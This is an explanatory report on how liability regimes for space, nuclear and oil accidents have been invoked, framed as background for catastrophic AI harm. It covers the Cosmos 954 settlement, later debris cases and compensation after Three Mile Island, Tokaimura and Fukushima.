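# Why liability regimes for nuclear, oil and space accidents are seldom invoked, and what that means for catastrophic AI harm

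## What a liability regime is, and what it means to invoke one

A liability regime is a set of rules, made before any accident, that determines who will pay for a certain kind of accident, up to what limit, from what funds, and which court or other body will handle claims. The United States adopted one for nuclear power in 1957, and within fifteen years treaties had extended the idea to reactors elsewhere, oil tankers and spacecraft. Invoking a regime means making a formal claim under its rules, whether or not anyone pays. Proposals to make AI developers pay for catastrophic harm often borrow from these regimes, so the regimes' record matters to that debate.

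Liability regimes have paid for oil spills and for nuclear accidents inside one country, but they have gone almost unused for space accidents and for nuclear harm that crosses a border. Governments have had a space liability treaty since 1972, yet McGill University's *Space Object Liability Beyond the Space Treaties* identifies only one claim by a state against another. By contrast, the International Oil Pollution Compensation Funds (IOPC Funds), two intergovernmental bodies that pay the victims of tanker spills, had dealt with nearly 160 incidents and paid some $1 billion by 2025, according to their *Liability and Compensation for Oil Pollution Damage* (2025). Their *2025 Annual Report* (2026) lists 15 open cases that year. For nuclear accidents inside one country, American insurers paid about $71 million in claims and legal costs over a single accident, and payments under Japan's nuclear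 liability law have run to trillions of yen.

Part of the confusion comes from treaties that never took effect. *Beyond the Liability Wall*, an article in the UCLA Law Review, describes more than a dozen treaties on liability for cross-border environmental damage, few of which had entered into force. Courts cannot apply a treaty that is not in force, so it will have no claims. Governments declining to use a treaty that is in force is a separate problem, and the oil funds have neither.

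### Paying afterwards and regulating beforehand

Ex post liability is a duty to pay once harm has happened. Regulation comes earlier. A government licenses the reactor, inspects the tanker or withholds permission for the launch, and the operator must comply whether or not anything goes wrong.

In *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety*, the economist Shavell (1983) set out four considerations for choosing between the two. The first is whether the operator or the regulator understands the risk better. If the operator does, liability works better because the threat of having to pay encourages precautions but leaves the operator to choose them. If the regulator does, a rule works better. The second is whether the operator could pay for all the harm. The third is whether anyone would sue, since harm may be spread thinly over many people or be hard to trace to its source. The fourth is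 administrative cost, since lawsuits cost money only after an accident, while inspectors cost money every year. Shavell concluded that liability suits ordinary accidents, and that activities with significant hazards to health or the environment need direct constraints in important respects.

Shavell (1984) then formalized the argument in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*. In the model, regulation falls short because the regulator lacks knowledge, and liability falls short because injurers may escape a suit or be unable to pay. Using both is generally better than relying on either alone. The result is theoretical and doesn't draw on accident data, but it fits what governments do, since reactors, tankers and rockets all face safety rules as well as liability.

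Liability compensates victims, and so acts as a kind of implicit insurance for them, as Shavell puts it elsewhere. It also deters harm, because an operator that expects to pay for harm has a reason to prevent it. Deterrence weakens when a company has fewer assets than the harm it may cause, a condition economists call being judgment-proof. Suppose a company has $1 billion and runs a 1-in-1,000 risk each year of doing $100 billion of harm. The expected harm is $100 million a year, so a precaution that removed the risk would be worth buying at any price below that. But the company can lose only its $1 billion, so its own expected loss is $1 million a year, and the threat of a lawsuit gives it no reason to spend more than about that much.

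Nuclear law also aimed to encourage companies to build reactors, which is in tension with deterrence. The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Nuclear liability* explains that the regimes were meant both to compensate victims and to spare the industry an "uncertain and potentially ruinous liability burden". The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief* likewise credits the ceiling on liability with helping to attract private investment in nuclear power. By that measure, the law had done part of its job once the plants were built, before anyone made a claim.

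### The parts of a regime

Most of the regimes draw on the same few devices.

Under strict liability, a claimant must prove the harm and its cause, but not fault. A tanker's owner must pay for a polluted beach even if the ship and its crew did nothing wrong, as the IOPC Funds' *Organisation Overview* explains. However, the tanker treaty exempts an owner who proves that the damage resulted from, for instance, an act of war or an exceptional and irresistible natural event.

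Channelling puts all liability to victims on one party. If an oil spill ruins people's nets or hotels, they can claim against the ship's owner but not against the pilot, the charterer or the salvage crew, unless that party intended the damage or recklessly risked it. The owner may still seek reimbursement from the others.

A liability cap is the most that the liable party must pay for one accident. For a tanker of up to 5,000 tons, the cap is 4.51 million Special Drawing Rights, a unit of the International Monetary Fund worth somewhat more than a dollar. Each additional ton adds 631, up to a maximum of 89.77 million, so a ship of 100,000 tons has a cap of about 64.5 million. An owner who caused the damage on purpose, or recklessly and knowing that it would probably follow, loses the cap. A few countries, including Germany, Switzerland and Japan, set no cap on what a nuclear operator may owe.

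Compulsory cover is insurance or other security that the law requires before the activity may take place. The owners of an American nuclear plant, for example, carry $500 million of private insurance for each reactor site.

A compensation fund is a permanent body, financed by an industry, that pays victims what the liable party does not. The main oil fund gets its money from companies that receive more than 150,000 tonnes of crude or heavy fuel oil by sea in a year.

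Each of these devices works less well without the others. Strict liability and channelling make a claim simple, but that is little use to victims if the defendant cannot pay, so insurance is compulsory. Insurers are far more willing to cover a known maximum than an open-ended sum, which is one argument for a cap on liability. After a very large accident, a cap leaves some victims without full compensation, and a fund can make up some of the difference.

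The *Convention on International Liability for Damage Caused by Space Objects* (1972), usually called the Space Liability Convention, makes the launching state itself liable. It sets no cap on liability, does not require insurance and creates no compensation fund.

| Family | Main instruments and year | Who is liable | Who may claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Space | Space Liability Convention, 1972 | The launching state | Governments |
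| Nuclear | Price-Anderson Act (United States), 1957; Paris Convention, 1960; Vienna Convention, 1963; Convention on Supplementary Compensation, 1997 | The operator of the reactor or other installation | People, businesses and public bodies with a loss |
| Oil | Civil Liability Convention, 1969, and Fund Convention, 1971, both revised in 1992; Supplementary Fund Protocol, 2003 | The ship's owner, then funds that oil receivers finance | People, businesses, local authorities and governments with a loss in a member state |

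### Two routes to payment

On the first route, whoever has suffered the loss claims from the operator, its insurer or a fund, and goes to court if they refuse to pay. The tanker treaty lets claimants go to the insurer without suing the shipowner first. Governments use this route too. A state that has paid to clean a beach can claim from the oil funds under the same criteria as a fishing family.

The other route is the state claim, in which one government demands compensation from another, on its own behalf or for its people. Under the Space Liability Convention, governments make these claims through diplomatic channels. Victims may instead sue in the launching state's courts, but their government cannot then bring a claim under the treaty for the same damage.

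States have been wary of this second route. The International Law Commission, the United Nations body that codifies and develops international law, reviewed the existing models when it drew up principles for hazardous activities that harm other countries. Its *Draft principles on the allocation of loss* (2006) report that states accept liability themselves essentially only for outer space. Elsewhere, liability falls mainly on the operator, whom the Commission describes as controlling the activity and benefiting from it. A state can still be held responsible for breaching its own duties, such as the duty to authorise and monitor dangerous activities with due care. The Commission treats such breaches separately, under the law of state responsibility, which requires the claimant to show that the state did something wrong.

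In practice, the two routes differ in who decides whether to claim. A fisher who has lost a season's income can file a claim without asking anyone. A householder whose roof is damaged by rocket debris cannot claim under the space treaty. A government would have to claim instead, and it may prefer to let the matter drop. The Orange County Bar Association's *Who Pays When You Get Hit by Space Debris* (2025) gives the example of Canada, which might not want to pursue the United States over one person's property damage. The treaty does not oblige a government to claim, so there may be no claim even when the cause of a loss is clear and a state is liable.

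### How an accident can end

For the people it harms, an accident can end in any of five ways:

- The operator, its insurer or a fund pays them under the regime's own rules.
- They get money under other law, such as the ordinary law of negligence or an environmental statute, perhaps because the regime does not reach the accident.
- Their government settles with the other government for a negotiated sum, and the paying side admits no legal duty. Lawyers call this an ex gratia payment.
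- Their own government pays them out of public money.
- Nobody pays, and the loss stays where it fell.

Victims of the same accident can have different outcomes. A claimant can invoke a regime and still get nothing because the evidence is poor or the rules do not cover that kind of loss. A government can also invoke a treaty and then accept a negotiated sum from a state that never concedes that the treaty obliged it to pay. That counts as an invocation, but the payment counts as a settlement because the treaty's rules did not determine the amount.

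### Counting claims against accidents

A count of claims can show whether people are reluctant to use a regime only when compared with the number of accidents that could have led to a claim. Nuclear transport is the extreme case. About 15 million packages of radioactive material travel each year by road, rail and sea, according to a World Nuclear Association figure cited in a workshop presentation on nuclear liability (Vasquez Maignan, 2024). There has never been a "nuclear incident" in the legal sense during transport. The liability rules for transport have therefore had nothing to compensate, but they still affect every such shipment, because none gets permission without the required insurance.

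A treaty that covers rare accidents may go unused simply because none has happened. If a kind of accident happens at random once every thirty years on average, there is about a 37 per cent chance that a given thirty-year period will pass without one. Thirty years without a claim under such a treaty would therefore be weak evidence that anyone had avoided using it.

The choice of denominator can make a regime look more or less used than it is. The relevant comparison for the single claim is the number of returning objects that have damaged something in another country. That number is far smaller than the total, because most objects burn up on the way down or fall into the sea. According to Toral (2025), almost 7,000 successful launches had put more than 20,000 satellites into orbit, and about a third of those satellites were no longer in space. Comparing one claim with those thousands of objects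 makes the regime look almost unused.

ITOPF, which advises the shipping industry on spills, draws on data about more than 10,000 tanker spills in *Oil tanker spill statistics 2021* (2022). The funds' 160 or so incidents are equal to less than 2 per cent of that number, but the two counts cover different things. ITOPF's figures start in 1970, whereas the funds began work in October 1978. ITOPF also includes light oils that the funds do not cover, and spills in countries that never joined. Most importantly, a fund need not be involved when the shipowner's insurer has paid all the compensation, although those payments also fall under the regime. The funds' count therefore understates how often compensation has been paid under the oil treaties. Even so, new cases are uncommon. In February, IOPC Funds (2026) told member states that no new incident likely to involve the main fund had come to light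 since the previous November.

A denominator can also be too narrow. Counting only the accidents that a treaty covered would make a treaty with few members look better than it is, by leaving out most accidents. For example, neither of the two older nuclear conventions applied to damage in the territory of a state that belonged only to the other, as the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *Nuclear Liability* points out, so victims there had no regime to invoke. It is better to start with every accident that did serious harm, then ask whether a regime covered the victims and, if it did, whether anyone claimed. The rarity of such accidents can explain why the list is short, but not why a government that was entitled to claim for one of them didn't.

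## Space accidents: claims between governments

Canada made the only known government claim under the Space Liability Convention. In January 1978, Cosmos 954, a Soviet satellite carrying a nuclear reactor, broke up over northern Canada. Three years later the Soviet Union paid C$3 million, about half of what Canada had asked for. Lawyers still disagree about whether the treaty had much influence on the payment.

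### The steps of a claim

The Space Liability Convention makes the launching state liable, meaning any state that launches the object, procures the launch or provides the territory or facility for it. Governments can therefore be liable for private launches. When a SpaceX rocket takes off from Texas, for example, the United States is a launching state. One object can have several launching states, and a victim's government may claim full compensation from any of them, leaving them to divide the cost.

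Under the Convention, damage means death, injury, harm to health, or loss of or damage to property. How much a claimant must prove depends on where the damage happened. On the ground, or to an aircraft in flight, the launching state is absolutely liable. It can avoid liability only to the extent that the claimant's side caused the damage intentionally or through gross negligence, and it loses that defence if its own space activity broke international law. In orbit, a launching state is liable for damage to another state's satellite only if it, or someone for whom it is responsible, was at fault. The Convention does not define fault.

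The victim's state of nationality has the first right to claim. If it doesn't claim, the state where the damage happened may do so, and after that the state where the victim permanently lives. The treaty doesn't cover the launching state's own nationals, foreigners who are helping with the flight, or foreigners whom the launching state has invited to watch from close by.

A government must present its claim within one year of the damage or of the identification of the launching state. This deadline applies even if the full extent of the damage is still unknown, but the government can revise the amount later. A government does not have to try the launching state's courts before claiming.

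The two governments then negotiate. If they haven't settled within a year of the claimant's notice that it has submitted its documents, either can demand a Claims Commission. Each appoints one member and together they choose a chairman. If they can't agree on a chairman within four months, either may ask the UN Secretary-General to appoint one within a further two months. A state cannot block the process by refusing to appoint its member, because the chairman then sits alone. The commission decides whether the claim is valid and how much is due, within a year unless it needs longer. If every period were used in full, a victim's government would have its award about three and a half years after the accident.

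The award binds the two states only if both have agreed that it will. Otherwise it is a recommendation, which they must "consider in good faith". This was a compromise between the Soviet Union and its allies, which had opposed binding awards during the drafting, and several other governments, which wanted awards to bind in all cases. According to the UN General Assembly's *International Co-operation in the Peaceful Uses of Outer Space* (1971), Canada proposed that any state could declare in advance that it would treat awards as binding towards other states that had accepted the same. The sponsors put the idea into the accompanying resolution instead of the treaty, and Canada withdrew its amendment. The committee then approved the draft by 90 votes to none, with Canada, Iran, Japan and Sweden abstaining.

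Canada also disliked the treaty's rule on the amount of compensation. According to Schwartz and Berlin's *After the Fall* (1982), it objected that victims could receive less for harm caused by a foreign spacecraft than for an ordinary accident at home. It wanted the law of the victim's country to determine the amount. The treaty instead refers to international law and "the principles of justice and equity".

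The United Nations' *Convention on the International Liability for Damage Caused by Space Objects* (1975) records that Canada, when it joined in February 1975, declared that it would accept a claims commission's decision as binding in disputes with states that had made the same declaration. The Soviet Union had not, so if a commission had heard the Cosmos 954 claim, the Soviet Union could have declined to pay what it recommended.

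### Cosmos 954

The satellite belonged to a Soviet naval system that tracked ships by radar. The radar needed a low orbit and a lot of power. Drag on large solar panels would have brought the satellite down too early, so the designers used a small reactor fuelled by uranium-235. *The "Liability Convention" in a Clash with Practice* (Pietkiewicz, 2023) describes the two safeguards. At the end of the satellite's life, a rocket motor was meant to push the reactor up to an orbit of 750 to 1,000 km, where it would stay for at least 250 years. If that failed, the reactor was supposed to burn up on the way down.

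The Soviet Union launched the satellite Cosmos 954 on 18 September 1977 and lost control of it on 28 October. The command to move its reactor to a higher orbit never took effect. American officials calculated that the satellite would fall in late January, asked Moscow for details, and on 18 January warned allied governments, including Canada's. None of these governments told the public.

The Soviet satellite Cosmos 954, which carried a nuclear reactor, entered Canadian airspace on the morning of 24 January 1978. Canada's statement of claim, reproduced in full in JAXA's *Settlement of Claim between Canada and the Union of Soviet Socialist Republics* (1981), describes the exchanges that followed. The Soviet ambassador told Canadian officials that day that Moscow had thought any surviving parts might come down near the Aleutian Islands, and that there could be only insignificant local pollution.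 The ambassador offered to send specialists. The Canadians replied that they urgently needed answers about the reactor, and asked again on 27 January, in February and in April. The Soviet embassy supplied some information in March and more on 31 May, by which time the main search was over.

The Canadian Armed Forces and the Atomic Energy Control Board ran the search, Operation Morning Light, with American help. Debris had fallen along a strip about 600 km long, from Great Slave Lake towards Baker Lake. By late March, four Hercules aircraft carrying gamma-ray detectors had flown 608 sorties, in cold that kept breaking the instruments. The teams recovered about 65 kg of material. All but two of the fragments were radioactive, some of them lethally. Very little of the material came from the reactor core, and Schwartz and Berlin noted four years later that much of the core was still missing.

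| Phase | Dates in 1978 | Spent (C$) | Claimed (C$) |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | 24 January to 20 April | 12,048,239.11 | 4,414,348.86 |
| II | 21 April to 15 October | 1,921,904.55 | 1,626,825.84 |
| Total | | 13,970,143.66 | 6,041,174.70 |

Canada claimed only 43 per cent of what it had spent. It left out the ordinary wages of its soldiers and officials, since it would have paid them anyway. *Liability for Damage Caused by Space Debris* (1989) attributes this choice to a strict reading of the treaty, under which compensation restores the victim to where it would have been without the damage. Canada also left out the American contribution, which cost about $3 million, and asked for no interest. It reserved the right to claim for damage that came to light later, and for interest and legal costs if the case went to a commission.

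Canada based its claim on treaties and on general international law, and meant each to be enough alone. The treaties were the Convention, which makes the launching state absolutely liable, and the Outer Space Treaty of 1967, which imposes a more general duty. Under general international law, Canada argued that the satellite had violated its sovereignty simply by coming down on Canadian territory, and that absolute liability for very dangerous activities had become a principle binding on every state.

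The difficulty was proving damage, because the debris had injured nobody and hit no building. Canada argued that the radioactive debris had damaged property by making part of its territory unfit for use, and that Canada had a duty to limit the harm by finding and removing the debris. The lawyer Peter Haanappel had already objected in 1978 that the treaty's definition of damage could not cover money spent on preventing harm that never happened or that nobody could measure.

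Schwartz and Berlin disagreed. They imagined an army that strays over a border while practising laying mines and afterwards can't say where it put them. The neighbouring country has to sweep the whole area. It may find only a few mines, but all of the land is less usable until it has been searched, and so all of it is damaged. Northern Canada was in a similar state in 1978. Their reading seems better, because if the treaty didn't cover clean-up costs, a government that left dangerous debris lying about might have a stronger claim than one that removed it.

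They found the sovereignty argument much weaker. The treaty is meant to compensate for loss, and the Soviet delegate had said during the drafting that it should not allow token damages. They thought Moscow would also have been right to insist that Canada, having claimed under the Convention, could not seek broader compensation under general law. This would have made little difference to Canada, which claimed only search and clean-up costs.

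The Soviet Union never accepted that the search was necessary. In May 1978 its embassy wrote that the external radiation would generally be safe for the population, and that Soviet authorities would have stopped such a search at once on their own soil. A year later it cited treaty provisions on returning astronauts and spacecraft that land abroad by accident as evidence that states tolerate such landings.

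Canada almost certainly presented its claim on 23 January 1979, about a day before the one-year limit expired. The limit ran from 24 January 1978. The January date appears in *Canada* (1979), a reprint of the diplomatic notes in the journal *International Legal Materials*, and in a footnote to *After the Fall*. The main text of *After the Fall* gives 23 March 1979, when a first claim would have been late. The March date may come from a second note, which Canada sent on 15 March with a schedule of costs.

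Talks began in February 1980 and continued in June and November. By mid-March 1980 a year had passed since Canada sent its cost schedule, so either government could probably have demanded a commission, but neither did. On 2 April 1981 they signed a three-article protocol in Moscow (Government of Canada, 1981). The Soviet Union agreed to pay C$3 million "in full and final settlement of all matters connected with the disintegration" of the satellite. The protocol contains no reference to the Convention, liability or damage. By accepting it, Canada also gave up the right it had reserved to claim for anything found later.

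### Was the Convention applied?

Pietkiewicz argues that the famous example of the treaty in action was a bargain between two governments. Diplomats settled the matter without convening a commission, and the protocol names no legal basis for the payment. On this view, the treaty's provisions are "dead".

The observation about the protocol is correct, but the conclusion goes too far. Canada's statement of claim names the Convention in its first paragraph and argues from its articles one by one. The Convention puts negotiation first and the commission second, so a claim settled by diplomats has still been made under the treaty. Schwartz and Berlin add that invoking the treaty put more pressure on the Soviet Union than an ordinary diplomatic complaint would have, because it had to settle within a year or face a commission. It is hard to know how much that pressure mattered, since the year passed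 with nothing but more meetings.

Canada invoked the regime, but the treaty's rules did not determine the amount paid. No one has had to decide what "damage" covers, so the next claimant will have to argue again about whether it includes clean-up costs.

Critics have also cited the C$3 million settlement as evidence that the treaty compensates badly, since Canada got just under half of its claim. *Liability for Damage Caused by Space Debris* calls this an oversimplification, because the figure reflected earlier lump-sum settlements between states, the question of whether to prolong the talks, and the politics of the moment. These are good reasons not to treat the payment as a finding that half of the claim was unjustified. But the payment still looks low, because Canada had claimed less than half of what it spent. It recovered about 21 per cent of its costs, three years later and without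 interest.

After Cosmos 954, the Soviet Union added a device to the satellites to eject the reactor core and break it into tiny particles if the climb to a higher orbit failed. Launches resumed in April 1980, and the device worked when Cosmos 1402 failed and came down over the South Atlantic in 1983. The Soviet Union had made the change a year before it agreed to pay Canada, so the international uproar is a more likely cause than the compensation.

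### The cases without a claim

Debris had been landing abroad for years before this. Schwartz and Berlin quote a newspaper count from July 1979 of at least 45 cases in which fragments of one country's rocket or satellite had landed in another. The only known casualty was a Cuban cow, and most of the cases would have given a government nothing to claim for. Students demonstrated with live cattle outside the American embassy in Havana, but there is no sign that Cuba ever made a formal claim.

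The American space station Skylab scattered tons of wreckage over the Australian desert in July 1979. NASA's general counsel had promised beforehand that the United States would pay for any damage, but nobody reported any, and Australia made no claim. In 2022 parts of a SpaceX capsule's cargo section came down on farmland in New South Wales, again without harm.

The collision of 10 February 2009 was different, because it destroyed something valuable. A working American communications satellite, Iridium 33, and a dead Russian military one, Cosmos 2251, hit each other about 790 km above Siberia. Neither government claimed against the other. An American claim would have needed proof of Russian fault, because the damage happened in orbit. Cosmos 2251 had been out of service since the 1990s and could not steer, and no binding rule obliged Russia to take a dead satellite out of orbit. The operator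 of Iridium 33 could have moved it but had not. A Russian rocket had also launched Iridium 33 from Baikonur, which made Russia a launching state of the satellite it would have been accused of destroying.

In March 2024 a piece of metal weighing about 0.7 kg went through the roof and floor of a house in Naples, Florida. It came from a pallet of old batteries that controllers had released from the International Space Station three years earlier. The cause was clear, since NASA examined the object and confirmed where it came from. But the support was NASA's own equipment and the family was American, and the Convention does not cover a launching state's own nationals. The family's lawyers claimed more than $80,000 from NASA under American law instead. Had the same object hit a house in Mexico, the United States would have been absolutely liable. (A Japanese rocket had carried the pallet up, so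 Washington might in theory have claimed against Tokyo. It is hard to imagine it doing so over its own hardware.)

Several cases followed within about a year. At the end of December 2024, a metal ring weighing roughly 500 kg fell on a Kenyan village, and its origin remained in doubt. In January 2025, SpaceX's Starship broke up during a test flight and dropped debris on the Turks and Caicos Islands, a British territory, where a vehicle reportedly suffered minor damage. In February, parts of a Falcon 9 upper stage that had failed to make its planned descent fell around Poznań in Poland. In June, another Starship exploded on a test stand in Texas, near the Mexican border, and Mexico's president, Claudia Sheinbaum, threatened legal action over debris and contamination in Mexico.

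Of these, the damaged vehicle looks like the simplest possible claim under the Convention. The launching state was obvious and Britain would not have had to prove fault, but it would have had to pursue the United States over one car. British officials did write to Washington before a later Starship flight to ask for a different launch site or trajectory. Mexico's case is less clear legally. The treaty covers attempted launches, but an engine test on the ground may not be one, and it has long been unclear whether harm such as littered beaches counts as damage to property.

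The one-year deadline has now passed for most of these claims. It expired in January 2026 for the Turks and Caicos debris, in February for Poznań and in June for the Texas explosion. Kenya may still be able to claim if someone identifies the ring's owner, because the one-year period can start from that date.

There is no public evidence of a second formal claim over any space accident. Two states could in principle have dealt with a small case privately, because the Convention requires a commission to publish its award but doesn't require governments to announce a claim or a settlement.

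| Event | Could a government have claimed? | Known outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Cosmos 954, Canada, 1978 | Yes | Claim for C$6.04 million; C$3 million paid |
| Skylab, Australia, 1979 | Only with proof of damage | No claim |
| Iridium 33 and Cosmos 2251, 2009 | Only with proof of fault | No claim |
| SpaceX capsule debris, Australia, 2022 | Only with proof of damage | No claim |
| Space station debris, Florida, 2024 | Not against the United States | Family claimed from NASA |
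| Metal ring, Kenya, 2024 | Only with the launching state identified and proof of damage | No known claim |
| Starship debris, Turks and Caicos, 2025 | Yes, for the vehicle | No known claim |
| Falcon 9 debris, Poland, 2025 | Only with proof of damage | No known claim |
| Starship test explosion, Mexico, 2025 | Doubtful | Threat of legal action; no known claim |

Leaving Florida aside, one government could conceivably have claimed against another in eight events. The right to compensation looks fairly clear in only two of them, Cosmos 954 and the damaged vehicle. The eight events led to one formal claim, no Claims Commission and one payment of C$3 million.

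## Nuclear accidents at home: one liable operator, a cap and state money

A person who loses a home to a reactor accident can claim compensation directly from the reactor's operator, without a government taking up the case. Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), which ran the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan, had received about 3.9 million applications for compensation by April 2025, according to its *Records of Applications and Payouts for compensation of Nuclear Damage* (2025).

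Finding the money has been harder. Insurance covered every payment to the public after the 1979 Three Mile Island accident in Pennsylvania. But for Fukushima, the cover required by Japanese law has supplied less than 2 per cent of the compensation, and the state has advanced nearly all the rest.

### The common design

National nuclear liability laws generally impose strict liability, channel it to the operator, require the operator to have financial cover and, in most countries, cap the amount it owes. Claims from one accident usually go to the courts of one country, and often to a single court, which can ration the money if there isn't enough. The state may pay for damage above the cap.

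The operator has few defences. War is the usual one, and some laws, including Japan's, also excuse an operator after an exceptionally severe natural disaster. Victims typically have ten years to bring a claim. Newer treaties allow thirty years for death and injury, because cancers can take decades to appear.

The United States reaches much the same result by different means. Victims may in principle sue anyone, but the plant's insurance covers whoever is found liable, so suppliers face little financial risk. Liability isn't automatically strict either. Operators give up most of their legal defences only after a severe release that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) classes as an "extraordinary nuclear occurrence", and the NRC decided that Three Mile Island was not one.

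### The American layers

Congress opened the nuclear industry to private companies in 1954, but uncertainty about liability slowed their entry, according to Brown (2021) in *Legislative History of Government Contractor Indemnification Under the Price-Anderson Act*, which was written for a group of nuclear contractors. Congress then passed the Price-Anderson Act in 1957.

The first money comes from ordinary insurance. The law sets the required amount at the most that private insurers will sell, which is now $500 million for each site. In 2025 the average premium was about $1.5 million a site. Other American property and liability policies exclude nuclear accidents, so a household near a plant can't claim on its own insurance.

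Above $500 million, the owners of all the country's large reactors share the bill through retrospective premiums, which they must all pay after any one of them has a large accident. Suppose an accident does $5 billion of damage. Insurance pays the first $500 million, and the owners split the other $4.5 billion equally among 95 reactors, or about $47 million per reactor. The law caps these premiums at about $158 million per reactor, plus a 5 per cent surcharge if that isn't enough.

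| Layer | Who pays | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Insurance | The site's insurers | $500 million |
| Retrospective premiums | Owners of 95 reactors, up to about $158 million each | About $15.0 billion |
| Surcharge | The same owners, up to about $7.9 million each | About $0.8 billion |
| Above about $16.3 billion | Whoever Congress decides | Not fixed |

The money in the second layer is collected from reactor owners only after an accident, and it would arrive slowly. The Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025) notes that no owner has to pay more than $24.7 million per reactor per year. At that rate, collecting the full $15 billion would take more than six years. A federal court must also approve a plan that sets priorities among claims before payments can exceed 15 per cent of the available funds.

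If losses exceed the limit, the law commits Congress to reviewing the accident and taking whatever action it thinks necessary. This is weaker than a backstop, which is a government promise to cover losses above what the liable party and its insurers can pay. The law also doesn't say where any extra money would come from.

Small reactors fall largely outside this arrangement. Those below 100 megawatts pay no retrospective premiums and carry at most $74 million of insurance. The federal government pays any further damage up to $560 million, the total limit that Congress set for all reactors in 1957. This mattered little when every commercial reactor was large, but the Congressional Research Service's *Nuclear Energy* (2026) lists several smaller designs now going through licensing, including an 80-megawatt reactor planned for Texas. Reactors of 100 to 300 megawatts at the same plant count as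 one reactor if together they produce no more than 1,300 megawatts. A plant with six 120-megawatt units would therefore owe at most $165.9 million in retrospective premiums, while six large reactors would owe nearly $1 billion.

The overall limit rose from about $715 million before 1988 to $7.3 billion that year, and is now $16.3 billion. The latest renewal, in March 2024, kept the same structure but moved the deadline for the NRC to extend cover to new reactors from the end of 2025 to the end of 2065. Existing reactors would have kept their cover without the renewal.

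### The same design in the treaties

Three sets of treaties apply these rules across borders. Claims go in principle only to the courts of the member country where the accident happened, and other members must recognise those courts' judgments.

| Treaty | Minimum compensation | Extra money | Main members |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris Convention, as revised in 2004 | €700 million from the operator | Public money up to €1.5 billion in all, for states in the linked Brussels Convention | France, Germany, Spain, Sweden, Britain |
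| Vienna Convention, 1963 | $5 million at the 1963 gold price | None | Russia, Ukraine, Czech Republic |
| Vienna Convention, as revised in 1997 | 300 million Special Drawing Rights, partly from the state if it chooses | None | Argentina, Poland, Romania, United Arab Emirates |
| Convention on Supplementary Compensation, 1997 | 300 million Special Drawing Rights, partly from the state if it chooses | Contributions from all members | United States, Japan, India, Canada |

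The revised Paris limits took effect only in 2022. A 1988 protocol links the Paris and Vienna systems for states that have joined it, so victims in one can claim after an accident in the other.

For an accident in the United States, contributions under the Supplementary Compensation treaty would add up to about $57 million, or a third of 1 per cent of what Price-Anderson provides. They would matter more in a country with a low cap. The nuclear liability treaties did not apply to the two worst accidents, because the Soviet Union belonged to none of them when Chernobyl exploded in 1986 and Japan had still not joined one at the time of the Fukushima accident in 2011.

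### Three Mile Island

On 28 March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island partly melted down. Little radiation escaped, but the governor of Pennsylvania advised pregnant women and families with young children nearby to leave. The insurers' representatives reached the area the next day. According to the American Nuclear Society's *The Price-Anderson Act*, they opened an office on 31 March, paid almost $12,000 that day, and by 2 April had advanced money to 2,400 people. In the end 3,170 claimants received about $1.2 million for the cost of leaving home, and 636 people received $92,000 for lost wages. Some families later sent back several thousand dollars they hadn't spent.

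People received this money without having to prove fault or wait for a court. This is probably the best that nuclear insurance has performed, though the sums were small and the insurers had $140 million to draw on.

The lawsuits took much longer. In September 1981 the insurers settled a class action by paying $20 million for economic losses within 25 miles of the plant and $5 million for a public health fund. About 2,000 people also claimed that radiation had made them ill. A federal judge dismissed their cases in 1996, finding too little evidence that they had received harmful doses. In 1999 an appeal court upheld the ruling against ten test plaintiffs but let the others continue. Their claims also failed, and the litigation ended in 2003.

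The NRC's total of about $71 million includes the cost of this litigation. The American Nuclear Society's breakdown up to 1997 lists $42 million in settlements and $28 million in expenses, so about 40 per cent of the money did not go to claimants. The whole total came from the first layer.

The insurance pools paid $151 million on all nuclear claims in the first 43 years of the Act, up to about 2000, though some accounts give that figure for Three Mile Island alone. No American accident has reached the second layer, so owners have never paid a retrospective premium.

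### Tokaimura

On 30 September 1999 workers at a uranium-processing plant in Tokaimura, Japan, poured too much enriched uranium into a tank and started a nuclear chain reaction that lasted about twenty hours. Two of the workers died. The authorities evacuated the nearest residents and told about 310,000 people to stay indoors.

The plant's operator, JCO, received about 8,000 claims, many of them from farms and food businesses whose customers had stopped buying. It paid about ¥15 billion on roughly 7,000 claims and settled most of them within about a year. A couple who ran a workshop near the plant sued over their health and lost, in a case that did not end until 2010.

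JCO's compulsory cover was only ¥1 billion. Most of the remaining compensation came from its parent company, Sumitomo Metal Mining, although the law made only JCO liable. If JCO had been independent, most claimants might have had to rely on the government.

### Fukushima: who was paid

The earthquake and tsunami of 11 March 2011 led to meltdowns in three reactors at Fukushima Daiichi, and about 470,000 people left their homes in the first days. Japan's 1961 nuclear liability law has no cap. TEPCO might have argued that the tsunami was an exceptional natural disaster, which would have freed it from liability. The government rejected that reading, and TEPCO accepted that it would have to pay.

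The courts could not hear three million or more claims one by one, so a committee of experts under the science ministry drew up guidelines in August 2011. They list the losses TEPCO should compensate, such as evacuation costs, lost income and sales lost because buyers feared contamination. They also set standard sums for some of them, including ¥100,000 a month for an evacuee's distress. The guidelines don't bind the courts, but TEPCO has used them to handle most claims itself.

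| Claimants, to April 2025 | Applications | Cases paid | Sum paid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individuals | 1,283,000 | 1,129,000 | ¥3,541.5 billion |
| Individuals, for voluntary evacuation | 2,056,000 | 1,986,000 | ¥447.1 billion |
| Businesses, including decontamination costs | 582,000 | 496,000 | ¥7,408.8 billion |

The figures are for cases, not people, since one person may claim several times. TEPCO had also made provisional payments of ¥155.5 billion. Ordinary individual cases averaged about ¥3.1 million each, while cases from people who left areas outside the official evacuation zones, or stayed there and worried, averaged about ¥225,000.

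Claimants who reject TEPCO's offer can go to a free state mediation centre, which has dealt with tens of thousands of cases and settled most of them. But TEPCO doesn't have to accept the settlements the centre proposes. When about 15,000 residents of the town of Namie applied together, TEPCO repeatedly refused the mediators' terms, and the centre gave up on the case in 2018.

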